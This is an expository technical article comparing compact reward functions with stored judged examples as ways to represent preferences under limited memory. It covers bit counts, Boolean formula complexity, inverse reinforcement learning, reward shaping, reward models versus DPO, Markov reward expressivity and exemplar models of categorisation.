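# Compact Reward Functions and Stored Examples as Ways to Represent Preferences Under Limited Memory

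## Preferences, reward functions, examples and memory

An agent that judges outcomes as good or bad has to store its standards in limited memory. It can store a short general rule that scores any outcome, or a few cases it has already judged and can compare with new ones. Someone buying apples might go by "firm and unbruised", or might remember two good apples and two bad ones and look for more like the good ones. An agent with unlimited memory could instead store a verdict for every outcome it will ever meet. When memory is scarce, the choice between a rule, examples or a mixture affects how the agent judges cases that nobody has judged before and what it gets wrong when space runs short.

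Several fields came to this question separately. In machine learning, it arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes as inferring an agent's reward function (its scoring rule) from its behavior. In psychology, it arose as a dispute about categories. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) reports that most theories of the time relied on stored examples, despite evidence that people look for the simplest category that fits what they have seen. The oldest version is in law and ethics, where a judge or moralist may decide a new case by its similarity to settled ones instead of deducing the answer from a statute or principle.

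### Eight figures and two labellings

Eight figures cover every combination of shape (square or triangle), colour (purple or yellow) and fill (full or empty). A figure has one feature "on" for being square, one for being purple and one for being full, so a full purple square has three features on and an empty yellow triangle has none. The agent wants four of the eight figures. Under labelling A, it wants the purple ones, so only colour matters. Under labelling B, it wants those with an odd number of features on, a property called parity.

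| Figure | Features on | Labelling A | Labelling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| full purple square | 3 | wanted | wanted |
| empty purple square | 2 | wanted | unwanted |
| full purple triangle | 2 | wanted | unwanted |
| empty purple triangle | 1 | wanted | wanted |
| full yellow square | 2 | unwanted | unwanted |
| empty yellow square | 1 | unwanted | wanted |
| full yellow triangle | 1 | unwanted | wanted |
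| empty yellow triangle | 0 | unwanted | unwanted |

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins built their 1961 study of classification on sets like this one. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight figures. Two choices count as the same type if swapping features, or swapping on for off, turns one into the other, which gives six types. Labelling A belongs to type I, which has six members. Labelling B belongs to type VI, which has only two, "odd" and "even". Psychologists still use both types. Most recently, Molinaro and Collins had people learn from such figures as goals in the experiments for *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

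A and B differ in how much an observer can learn from part of a figure. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, measured how much uncertainty about the label remains once the observer knows some of the features. For type I, knowing the right feature removes all uncertainty. For type VI, a whole bit remains after the observer learns any one or two features. Under B, somebody who knows that a figure is purple and full but can't see its shape has learned nothing about whether the agent wants it.

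### The terms

A preference is a judgement that one outcome is better than another, for example that a purple triangle is better than a yellow one. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For labelling A, it could assign 1 to a purple figure and 0 to a yellow one. Arora and Doshi note that multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the best course of action unchanged, so 30 and 10 would work as well as 1 and 0.

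Every reward function implies a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences don't match any reward function. For example, if an agent prefers squares to triangles, triangles to circles and circles to squares, its preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of one number to each shape can match them. The agent can still store them as a list of three comparisons.

Much work on inverse reinforcement learning uses reward functions that are weighted sums, $R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$, where each $\phi$ is a number describing one feature of the situation and each $w$ is its weight. A weight of 1 on purple and 0 on the other two features reproduces labelling A. No choice of weights reproduces labelling B, even with a cut-off on the total, because changing yellow to purple always moves the sum in the same direction. Under B, that change turns an empty triangle from unwanted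 to wanted, but an empty square from wanted to unwanted.

A compact reward function has a description much shorter than a list of the judgements it yields. Arora and Doshi call reward functions in general a succinct form of an agent's preferences, and some researchers claim that reward is the most succinct description of a task.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, while a reward function rates how good each outcome is. Suppose a machine has two levers and the left one delivers purple figures. "Pull left" is a good policy for an agent with labelling A. If somebody rewires the levers, the policy fails but the reward function still applies. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, give this as a reason to learn an expert's reward function instead of copying the expert's actions.

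A stored example is a remembered case together with the judgement on it, such as a full purple square judged "wanted", or a remembered comparison of two outcomes. The example set is all the stored examples that the agent consults when it judges a new case. The agent also needs a similarity measure, a rule for how alike two cases are and therefore how much a stored example counts when judging a new one. The simplest measure here is the number of matching features, so a full yellow square scores two out of three against the full purple square. The agent uses exemplar-based generalisation when it judges a new case by its overall likeness to remembered ones, and rule-based generalisation when it judges by the few features that decided earlier cases.

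The interpreter is whatever turns the stored material into a verdict, such as a detector for the colour purple, a similarity measure, or a language model that reads a written principle. The memory budget is the number of bits or example slots available for storing preferences, such as 100 bits or four slots. Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a stated language, and the choice of language matters a good deal.

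### Counting the bits

Identifying one of N possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. There are six one-feature rules for the eight figures, since the agent may want either value of any of three features, so identifying one rule takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. This is an average for many such choices stored together, and a rule stored alone needs three whole bits. A full table, with the figures in a fixed order and one bit for the verdict on each, takes 8 bits. If the agent already knows that exactly four figures are wanted, 70 possibilities remain and about 6.1 bits are enough. One labelled example takes 4 bits, three for the features and one for the verdict, so two examples take as much space as the whole table.

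At this size, examples are not worth using, and even the rule saves only about five bits. This changes when the figures have more features.

| Stored item | 3 binary features | 20 binary features |
|---|---|---|
| a one-feature rule | 2.6 bits | 5.3 bits |
| one labelled example | 4 bits | 21 bits |
| one comparison of two outcomes | 7 bits | 41 bits |
| a full table of verdicts | 8 bits | 1,048,576 bits |

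With 20 features there are 40 one-feature rules and a little over a million possible figures. The memory needed for a rule grows logarithmically with the number of features, the memory needed for an example grows linearly, and the table doubles in size with every feature added. An agent with a budget of 1,000 bits can store the rule and leave more than 99 per cent of its memory free, or it can store 47 examples. It can't store even a thousandth of the table, so an agent that relies on examples must use the similarity measure to judge nearly every figure.

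These bit counts are favorable to the rule because they assume that the agent's wants happen to match one of 40 very simple patterns. Suppose it wants all purple figures except one. Storing the exception takes another 20 bits or so, nearly four times the length of the rule itself. Dropping the exception is lossy compression. It shortens the description, but the agent can no longer recover one of its original judgements. Whether the shorter description is worth that loss depends on how much the one figure matters, which the bit count doesn't measure.

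### How compactness depends on the language

Labelling B can't be described in the language of one-feature rules. If we add two rules to that language, "an odd number of features on" and "an even number on", the list has eight entries, and each takes exactly 3 bits to specify, including the one that describes B. The description of A grows from 2.6 bits to 3 because the agent has to distinguish it from more alternatives.

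Psychologists have mostly measured the complexity of concepts by the length of logical formulas instead of in bits. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, used the shortest formula made of "and", "or" and "not" that picks out the right figures, and measured its length in literals, meaning the number of times features appear in it. Written as a plain list of conjunctions ("square and purple and full, or square and yellow and empty, or ..."), each of the six types takes 12 literals, three for each of four figures. The shortest formula reduces this to one literal for Type I but only to 10 for Type VI. The shorter formula for labelling B says that a square must be both purple and full or neither, and a triangle must be exactly one of the two. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) instead counts the operators in a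 concept, so "between 5 and 10", written $(x > 5) \land (10 > x)$, has a complexity of 3.

For 20 features, the plain list for parity has 524,288 conjunctions of 20 literals each, because no two wanted figures differ in just one feature and so no two conjunctions merge into a shorter one. That is over ten million literals, far longer than the full table it was supposed to replace. A nested formula needs only 448 literals. It splits the features into halves, requires that exactly one half has an odd count, and repeats this inside each half. It can't get much shorter, because Khrapchenko's bound, which *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) uses, requires at least $n^2$ literals for n features, here 400. The same paper proves that with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or", the size of a parity formula grows exponentially in a root of n, so any agent restricted to such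 shallow formulas faces this growth. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a closely related bound.

A concept that takes a long expression in one language can take a short one in a language with a suitable basic operation. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) give the example of "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. "Red or square, but not both" is long when written with "and", "or" and "not", but short when exclusive or is a basic operation. They conclude that the concept is no more complex than plain "red or square" in any "independent, objective sense". With exclusive or, parity over 20 features can be written as the 20 features joined by 19 exclusive ors. Pape and colleagues write that no set of rules separates the two classes of type VI. This is wrong as a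 general statement, because the rule "odd number of features on" separates them perfectly. But a learner that cannot express oddness gains little over a list.

The standard answer to this worry about language comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest program that outputs a given string. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines the complexity $K_F(x)$ as the length of the shortest description from which a machine F produces x. The invariance theorem states that some machine T satisfies $K_T(x) \le K_F(x) + c_F$ for every x, where the constant $c_F$ depends on F but not on x. Switching from F to T therefore lengthens the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with Lisp and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for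 long enough strings. Piantadosi and colleagues grant in a footnote that this comes close to resolving the puzzle.

The constant difference in description length between two languages can be ignored for very long strings, but it may be larger than everything an agent with little memory has to store. The table for eight figures is 8 bits long, and the table for 20 features is about 131 kilobytes, which is smaller than the Python interpreter. A tailor-made language can also give any single labelling a short description, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out for strings in general. No language can do this for most labellings at once, because there are 256 labellings of the eight figures and only eight codes of three bits.

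### The interpreter and its hidden cost

The constant in the invariance theorem is the length of a program, written in one language, that runs descriptions written in the other. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* calls this program an interpreter or compiler. Similarly, the agent can interpret the 2.6 bits for "all wanted figures are purple" only if it already has the list of six rules and some way to detect purple.

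Stored examples depend on an interpreter just as much, though this is easier to miss. Suppose the agent has kept only "full purple square: wanted" and now meets a full yellow square. If it counts matching features, two of three agree, and the new figure resembles a wanted one. If it compares only colour, the two figures have nothing in common. With that second similarity measure, and the convention that anything unlike a wanted case is unwanted, the single stored example reproduces labelling A for all eight figures. But choosing colour from the three features takes about 1.6 bits, and the example adds one more bit by showing which colour is wanted. The total is 2.6 bits, the same as for the rule, so the agent has stored most of the rule in its similarity measure.

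Feature detectors can hide information in the same way. An agent's senses might report shape, fill and whether the number of features on is odd, but never report colour directly. Labelling B is then a one-feature rule. Labelling A becomes parity, because a figure is purple exactly when an odd number of the three reported features are on. Labelling B is now the easy one and labelling A the hard one, although the figures and what the agent wants have not changed.

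Whether the interpreter should count towards the memory limit depends on what else the agent uses it for. If an agent already uses colour vision for other purposes, colour vision can reasonably be left out of the memory needed to store a preference for purple, but a detector used for only one preference should be counted. Counting the interpreter makes the most difference when it is a language model. A principle such as "avoid needless harm" fits in a few dozen bytes of text, while the model that applies it may have many billions of parameters. A list of judged cases interpreted by the same model also depends on those parameters, so counting only the stored text can make either form seem to need less memory than it does.

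## What makes a reward function compact

Most compact reward functions in machine learning are weighted sums of features, written $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $s$ is a state, the agent's whole situation at one moment. If the agent already has detectors for the $k$ features, it only needs to store their weights. At $b$ bits per weight, this takes $kb$ bits, no matter how many states there are.

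Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this form on a 128-by-128 grid. They split the grid into 64 square blocks and used one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside it. At 8 bits per weight, the 64 weights take 512 bits, while a table with an 8-bit score for each of the 16,384 cells takes 131,072. Only about one block in ten carried any reward, so listing only those blocks takes even fewer bits. Each listed block needs 6 bits to identify it and 8 for its weight, which comes to about 90 bits for a typical grid.

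Eight bits per weight are enough here because the reward in each cell depends on a single weight, and with 256 levels between −1 and 1, rounding changes that weight by at most about 0.004. When many features are on at once, the rounding errors can add up, and the agent may need more bits per weight.

Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm found weights that reproduced each style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for careful driving and +0.234 for a style in which the driver tries to hit other cars. Storing the 15 weights for a style at 8 bits each takes 120 bits, and all five styles share the same feature detectors.

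A weighted sum isn't always compact. Abbeel and Ng point out that it can represent any reward function if every pair of state and action has its own feature, but the weights are then just a table with one entry per pair. A weighted sum saves memory when a few features capture what matters. They also remark that the true reward in driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as personal happiness, but very hard to write as a function of the states.

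### Differences that do not affect behaviour

Two different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. An agent that uses its reward function only to choose how to behave can therefore store whichever one takes less memory. In the simplest case, one function is a positive multiple of the other. For example, weights of 0.13, 0.26 and −0.39 rank policies in the same order as weights of 1, 2 and −3, which fit in three bits each.

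A less obvious case saves much more. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a purple figure in cell 5. One button moves the agent one cell right and another moves it one cell left. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the figure, which ends the run, and nothing before that. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9.

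Now give every cell a number Φ, called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential is minus the number of cells left to the figure, it is 0 at the figure and −2 in cell 3. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 then adds 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and moving back to cell 2 adds 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7.

| Route from cell 3 | Original reward | Added by potentials | Total |
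|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.900 | 2.000 | 2.900 |
| left, right, right, right | 0.729 | 2.000 | 2.729 |

The additions cancel along the way because each later cell's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, both at the same discount. Only the starting cell's potential remains, so every route from cell 3 gains exactly 2 and the direct route keeps its lead of 0.171.

This is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it preserves the best policy, and that any other added term may change the best policy unless we make further assumptions about the environment. For example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step towards the figure and loses nothing for steps away from it. Going straight to the figure from cell 3 is worth 2.8, but moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever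 is worth about 5.3, so the agent does best by never arriving. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to added rewards that don't come from a potential.

A reward function can therefore be far longer than the task requires. On the large grid, an 8-bit potential for every cell would add 131,072 bits to a 512-bit reward function without changing the best behaviour. Those bits can still help during learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore guides the agent's search, and the agent can discard it once it has finished learning.

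The saving applies only when the reward function is used to judge whole runs of behaviour. With the potentials added, a move from cell 1 to cell 2 scores 1.3 and a move from cell 3 to cell 4 scores 1.1, although the original reward is 0 for both. An agent that uses its reward function to judge isolated moves can't treat the two versions as the same.

### The argument for storing a reward function

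According to Abbeel and Ng, all of reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function defines a task in a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" way than a policy does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* credits nearly the same words to Ng and Russell. Their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms of this kind, and Abbeel and Ng built on them.

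As a reason to store and learn rewards instead of policies, the claim rests on three premises:

- The reward function is shorter than the policy it leads to.
- A learner needs fewer data to learn something shorter.
- The reward function stays correct when the environment changes.

### Whether the reward is shorter than the policy

On the grid, the reward function is much shorter than the policy. The agent has four actions, so a table of what to do in each of the 16,384 cells takes 32,768 bits, 64 times as much as the reward function's weights. In the corridor, the policy is shorter. "Always go right" is one of two one-direction policies, so it takes 1 bit, while specifying which of five cells holds the figure takes 2.3 bits.

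The shortest reward function is never much longer than the shortest policy, because any policy that fixes one action per state can be turned into a reward function that gives 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. An agent can also compute a policy from a reward function if it has a model of the environment and a planning procedure, so the shortest policy is at most about as long as the reward function, the model and the planner put together. The 64-fold saving on the grid doesn't count the memory needed for the model and the planner. This is reasonable for an agent that uses them for many tasks, but an agent with one task in an unchanging environment may do better to store the policy, which also lets it act without planning each time.

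With language models, the premise that the reward is simpler than the policy fails if we count parameters. Developers usually make a reward model by copying the language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that common reward models are at least as complex as the policies they train. If the reward is still simpler in some sense, the difference has to lie in what the network computes.

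### Whether the shorter description needs fewer data

Abbeel and Ng proved a result that supports this premise for weighted sums. Let m be the number of demonstrations, ε the acceptable shortfall compared with the expert, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Their method succeeds if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The formula depends on the number of features, k, but not on the number of states. About 19,000 demonstrations are enough with 15 features, and about 100,000 with 64, if we allow a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5 per cent chance of failure. These are worst-case guarantees, and the method needed far fewer demonstrations in experiments.

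The grid experiment compared a method that learned reward weights with methods that imitated the expert directly. One imitator repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. Others used compact policies with one rule of action per block. The compact policies did better than plain mimicry at first but never reached the expert's level, because the best action can differ within a block. The method that learned reward weights approached the expert after only a few demonstrations. Some of its advantage must come from having an exact description of how actions move the agent and a program that solved for the best policy, neither of which the imitators used.

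Fine-tuning a language model gives a more even comparison, because both routes can start from the same network and the same data. The data are pairs of completions of one prompt, each pair labelled with the completion people preferred. Offline methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjust the model's probabilities directly to make preferred completions more likely. Online methods first train a reward model on the pairs, then train the language model on the reward model's scores for new completions it writes. Online methods have tended to work better, and Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why.

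They begin with a reason to expect a tie. Both routes usually assume that people prefer completion $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ with probability

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A policy can play the part of the reward r here if we let r(ξ) be the logarithm of the probability with which the policy writes ξ. Offline training then amounts to finding the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the recorded preferences.

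Online training does this in two stages. It finds the best-fitting reward function, then the policy with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. With no other constraint, that policy gives each completion a probability proportional to $e^{r(\xi)}$. Suppose the functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. Then the first stage minimises the same error over the same set as offline training, so it finds the same function, $\log \hat\pi(\xi)$. The second stage exponentiates this function, which recovers $\hat\pi(\xi)$. For example, if offline training gives three completions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first stage of online training finds the logarithms of these probabilities and the second converts them back.

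The theorem assumes perfect optimisation. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the usual case in which training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, provided the policies the proof requires are available to the learner.

Information theory also gives a reason to expect the online route to do worse. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the data's source than the data do. A reward model trained on people's comparisons can therefore lose information about their preferences but cannot add any. Using it to score new completions adds no human judgements, since nobody has looked at those completions.

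### Checking and generating

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two methods on summaries of forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons and language models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO as the optimiser for both methods to keep them alike. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new pair to train on. With another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

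They tested several explanations for the online advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. They also built a narrower data set from a single model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round still improved on the offline policy, which counts against the idea that the advantage comes from reward models making better use of varied data. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than reward models built from a policy's log-probabilities, even with the same starting network and data.

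One explanation for compact reward functions is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If a simple function can recognise good summaries, a learner with a bias towards simple functions may find it from few comparisons, even though its network could represent far more complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then only has to find the best policy for that function, while offline training searches all policies, including many that aren't best for any simple reward.

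To learn which outcomes are good in a maze, a learner needs to see some routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, each preferred to some alternative, whereas to learn the policy directly, it needs evidence about which way to turn at every cell.

This also explains why a policy's log-probabilities make a poor compact reward function. The probability of the next word depends on how well every possible continuation would turn out, so it already includes the results of planning. Computing the log-probabilities from a policy only requires taking logarithms, but computing the policy from a simple reward function requires solving the whole planning problem. Although the two forms determine each other, one can be much harder to learn than the other.

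If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They asked for two-word summaries, cutting the maximum length from 53 tokens (word pieces) to 5, which left little to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by only about 1 per cent. In a separate test, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. Computing this score requires knowing the reference summary for each post, and a system that knows it could output it directly. Online training brought no improvement here, although further offline training raised the score a little, so the policy still had room to improve.

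Each of these tests changes something else too. Two-word summaries leave less room for one model to beat another. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the references for new posts, so it may have failed just because it was inaccurate. The evidence from model size is more direct. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as models of the same size. Together, the results make a fairly good case that a model can be simpler if it only has to judge summaries rather than write them. They don't measure how much simpler, because nobody has a reliable way to count the bits that a trained network actually uses.

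A short reward function helps a learner that prefers simple functions when the true reward is simpler than the policy. The theorem shows that it doesn't help a learner that treats all functions in its class alike. Enough comparisons would fully determine the policy too, and Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish in that limit, though it hadn't begun to shrink in their experiments.

### When demonstrations do most of the work

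Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report a case in which a scoring function added very little. They wrote 1,877 synthetic tasks about failed training runs. In each task, a model must read a faulty configuration and some logs, name the fault, and correct the settings. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 1,200 correct answers, then trained it further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

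| Training | Mean score, familiar kinds of task | Mean score, shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Before the full run, Sagtani and Garg committed to comparing the last two rows on two of the harder groups of tasks. Reinforcement learning added 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar kinds of task (95 per cent interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted tasks (0.02 to 0.68). The first interval includes zero and the second only just excludes it. Each kind of training was run only once, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs.

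After the demonstrations, the model could still have gained 17 points on the familiar tasks and 14.5 on the shifted ones, so a lack of room to improve wasn't the cause. But on more than half of the familiar tasks it hadn't fully solved, it got the same score on all three attempts, which suggests that it repeated the same mistake. When every answer in a group scores the same, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. Sagtani and Garg offer this as a hypothesis, and it seems plausible.

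The experiment is a weaker test of the argument for rewards than it may look. The grading program was correct from the start, so nobody had to learn a reward function, and the study doesn't test whether rewards take less data to learn than policies. The program also has to solve each task to check the model's answer, and Swamy and colleagues' explanation would predict little gain from reinforcement learning in such a case. The demonstrations were perfect too, because they came from the same generator as the tasks.

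Sagtani and Garg's synthetic benchmark shows that an exact scoring function doesn't always add much once a model has good examples. It can't show how often the function adds little, because they used only one small model, one subject and 60 steps of one algorithm. Their shifted tasks changed the wording and the variants of the faults but stayed within that subject.

### Whether the reward survives a change of environment

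Rewiring the levers in the earlier example made the policy wrong but left the reward function correct. Whether a reward function stays correct after such a change depends on how the agent stores it. For example, if somebody swaps the two buttons in the corridor, an agent that stores "1 for reaching cell 5" can work out that it now has to press left.

Suppose instead that the agent had learned the version with potentials and stored each number by cell and button, with 1.1 for pressing right in cell 3, 1.2 in cell 2 and 1.3 in cell 1. After the swap, pressing right takes it away from the figure, and its best behaviour according to the stored numbers is to walk to cell 1 and press right against the wall forever, earning 1.3 a press. Before the swap, this reward function led to exactly the same best behaviour as the short one, because the potentials cancelled as long as each button led to its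 original cell.

A learner that only watches an expert in one environment can't easily tell such versions apart. As Arora and Doshi note, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives 0 to everything. Abbeel and Ng's method is guaranteed to find a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's standards, in the environment where the expert was observed, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the expert's reward function. A later paper, *Learning Robust Rewards With Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents a method designed to recover rewards that still work when the environment's dynamics change. Only some reward functions transfer in this way, and a learner may have to do extra work to find one.

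Even a designer who knows the task perfectly may not find a reward function that works in every environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task by which behaviours are acceptable, and proves that for some tasks no single reward function suits several environments, even though each environment has a suitable one. This is less of a concern when only outcomes matter, as in the corridor, because acceptable behaviour should then change when the buttons are swapped. It remains a concern when the way of acting is part of what somebody wants, for example when a robot must never take a certain route.

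### Tasks that no such reward can express

So far, the reward has depended only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function of any length. Such tasks exist in each of the three kinds they considered: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of histories.

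Their simplest examples resemble labelling B, where no weighted sum of single features could pick out the wanted figures. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of what it does, and each room has a left and a right lever. The acceptable policies are those that use different levers in the two rooms. Write LR for left in the first room and right in the second, and so on. The value V of a policy is a sum of one term for each room, and each term depends only on the lever used there. LR and RL together use both levers in both rooms, and so do LL and RR. Therefore

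$$V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR).$$

If LR and RL were both better than LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward function can put the two acceptable policies above the other two. Abel and colleagues give the more everyday example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose which one.

An agent can get round this if the state includes which lever it pulled last. A reward of 1 for pulling a different one is then enough. This takes one bit of memory while the agent acts, and the reward function remains short. Not every task can be fixed with so little memory. The number of possible histories doubles with each pull, and Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over whole histories.

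Inexpressible tasks aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, but it requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. If rewards can take only finitely many values, as they must when each is stored in a fixed number of bits, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so it has no efficient general method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

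## How stored examples produce a judgement

An agent that judges new cases from stored examples needs a similarity measure and a way to combine the stored verdicts into one. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* divides psychological models of categories into three similar parts: a summary of the known members, a similarity function, and a function that turns similarities into the probability of each answer.

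An agent can store every remembered member of a category, as in an exemplar model, or only their average, as in a prototype model. Under labelling A, the average wanted figure is fully purple and the average unwanted figure is fully yellow, so the two averages are enough to judge all eight figures. Under labelling B, each feature is on in two of the four wanted figures and two of the four unwanted ones. The two averages are therefore identical, and an agent that stored only the averages couldn't judge any figure.

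### Letting the nearest examples vote

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to find the k stored examples most similar to the new case x and average their scores:

$$\hat v(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v(x_i).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the nearest neighbours and $v(x_i)$ is the score stored with each. If the examples are only labelled "wanted" or "unwanted", the agent uses the majority label among the neighbours. This method, k-nearest neighbours, involves no fitting beforehand, so the agent does all the computation when a new case arrives.

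This can be tested on the eight figures by hiding the verdict on one figure and taking a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours. If the agent counts matching features, these neighbours are the figures that differ from it in a single feature. For the full purple square, they are the empty purple square, the full purple triangle and the full yellow square. Under labelling A, the agent wants the first two but not the third, so the vote is two to one for "wanted", which is correct. The vote is also two to one for the correct verdict on every other figure, because only one of its three neighbours has a different colour.

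Under labelling B, changing any one feature switches the count between odd and even, so all three neighbours have the opposite verdict to the hidden figure. The vote is therefore unanimous and wrong for all eight figures. More memory doesn't help, because even with 20 features and every figure but one in memory, the 20 nearest neighbours of the missing figure all have the opposite verdict.

The other four types of labelling fall between these two or do as badly as B.

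| Type | Example of what the agent wants | Correct votes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| I | purple figures (labelling A) | 8 |
| II | purple squares and yellow triangles | 0 |
| III | purple squares and full triangles | 4 |
| IV | figures with at least two features on | 2 |
| V | labelling A with the verdicts on the two full squares swapped | 2 |
| VI | figures with an odd number of features on (labelling B) | 0 |

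The test is somewhat biased against the vote. Hiding a wanted figure leaves three wanted figures and four unwanted ones, so most of the remaining examples have the opposite label. Over all 70 labellings, the vote gets about three figures in eight right, while guessing would get four. Still, a single swap turns labelling A into type V and reduces the correct votes from eight to two.

These scores also depend on how the agent measures similarity. An earlier example was an agent whose senses report shape, fill and whether an odd number of features are on. If that agent counts matches among those three reports, its votes are right for all eight figures under labelling B and wrong for all eight under labelling A.

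### Similarity that falls with distance

A vote among k neighbours gives the nearest and the k-th nearest the same weight and ignores the next one entirely. The generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986 to explain how people categorise things, uses every stored example and gives the closer ones more weight. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* gives its formulas for features that are either on or off. The distance between a new case i and a stored example j is

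$$d_{ij} = c\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|,$$

where $x_{ik}$ is 1 if feature k is on in case i and 0 if it is off. The attention weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and the sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls. The similarity is $\eta_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$, and the probability of the verdict "wanted" is the share of total similarity that belongs to wanted examples:

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{wanted}} \eta_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{wanted}} \eta_{ij} + \sum_{j \in \text{unwanted}} \eta_{ij}}.$$

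Suppose an agent with labelling A has stored three examples and meets a full purple triangle. The agent gives each feature a weight of one third and has a sensitivity of 3, so each differing feature adds 1 to the distance.

| Stored example | Verdict | Features that differ | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full purple square | wanted | shape | 1 | 0.368 |
| full yellow triangle | unwanted | colour | 1 | 0.368 |
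| empty yellow triangle | unwanted | colour, fill | 2 | 0.135 |

The probability of "wanted" is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135), or 42 per cent, so the agent slightly favours "unwanted", which is wrong. If it attends only to colour, the purple square is at distance 0 and both yellow triangles are at distance 3, and the probability rises to 91 per cent. If it attends only to shape, the probability falls to 2 per cent. The same three examples can therefore produce very different judgements of this figure, depending on how the agent divides its attention.

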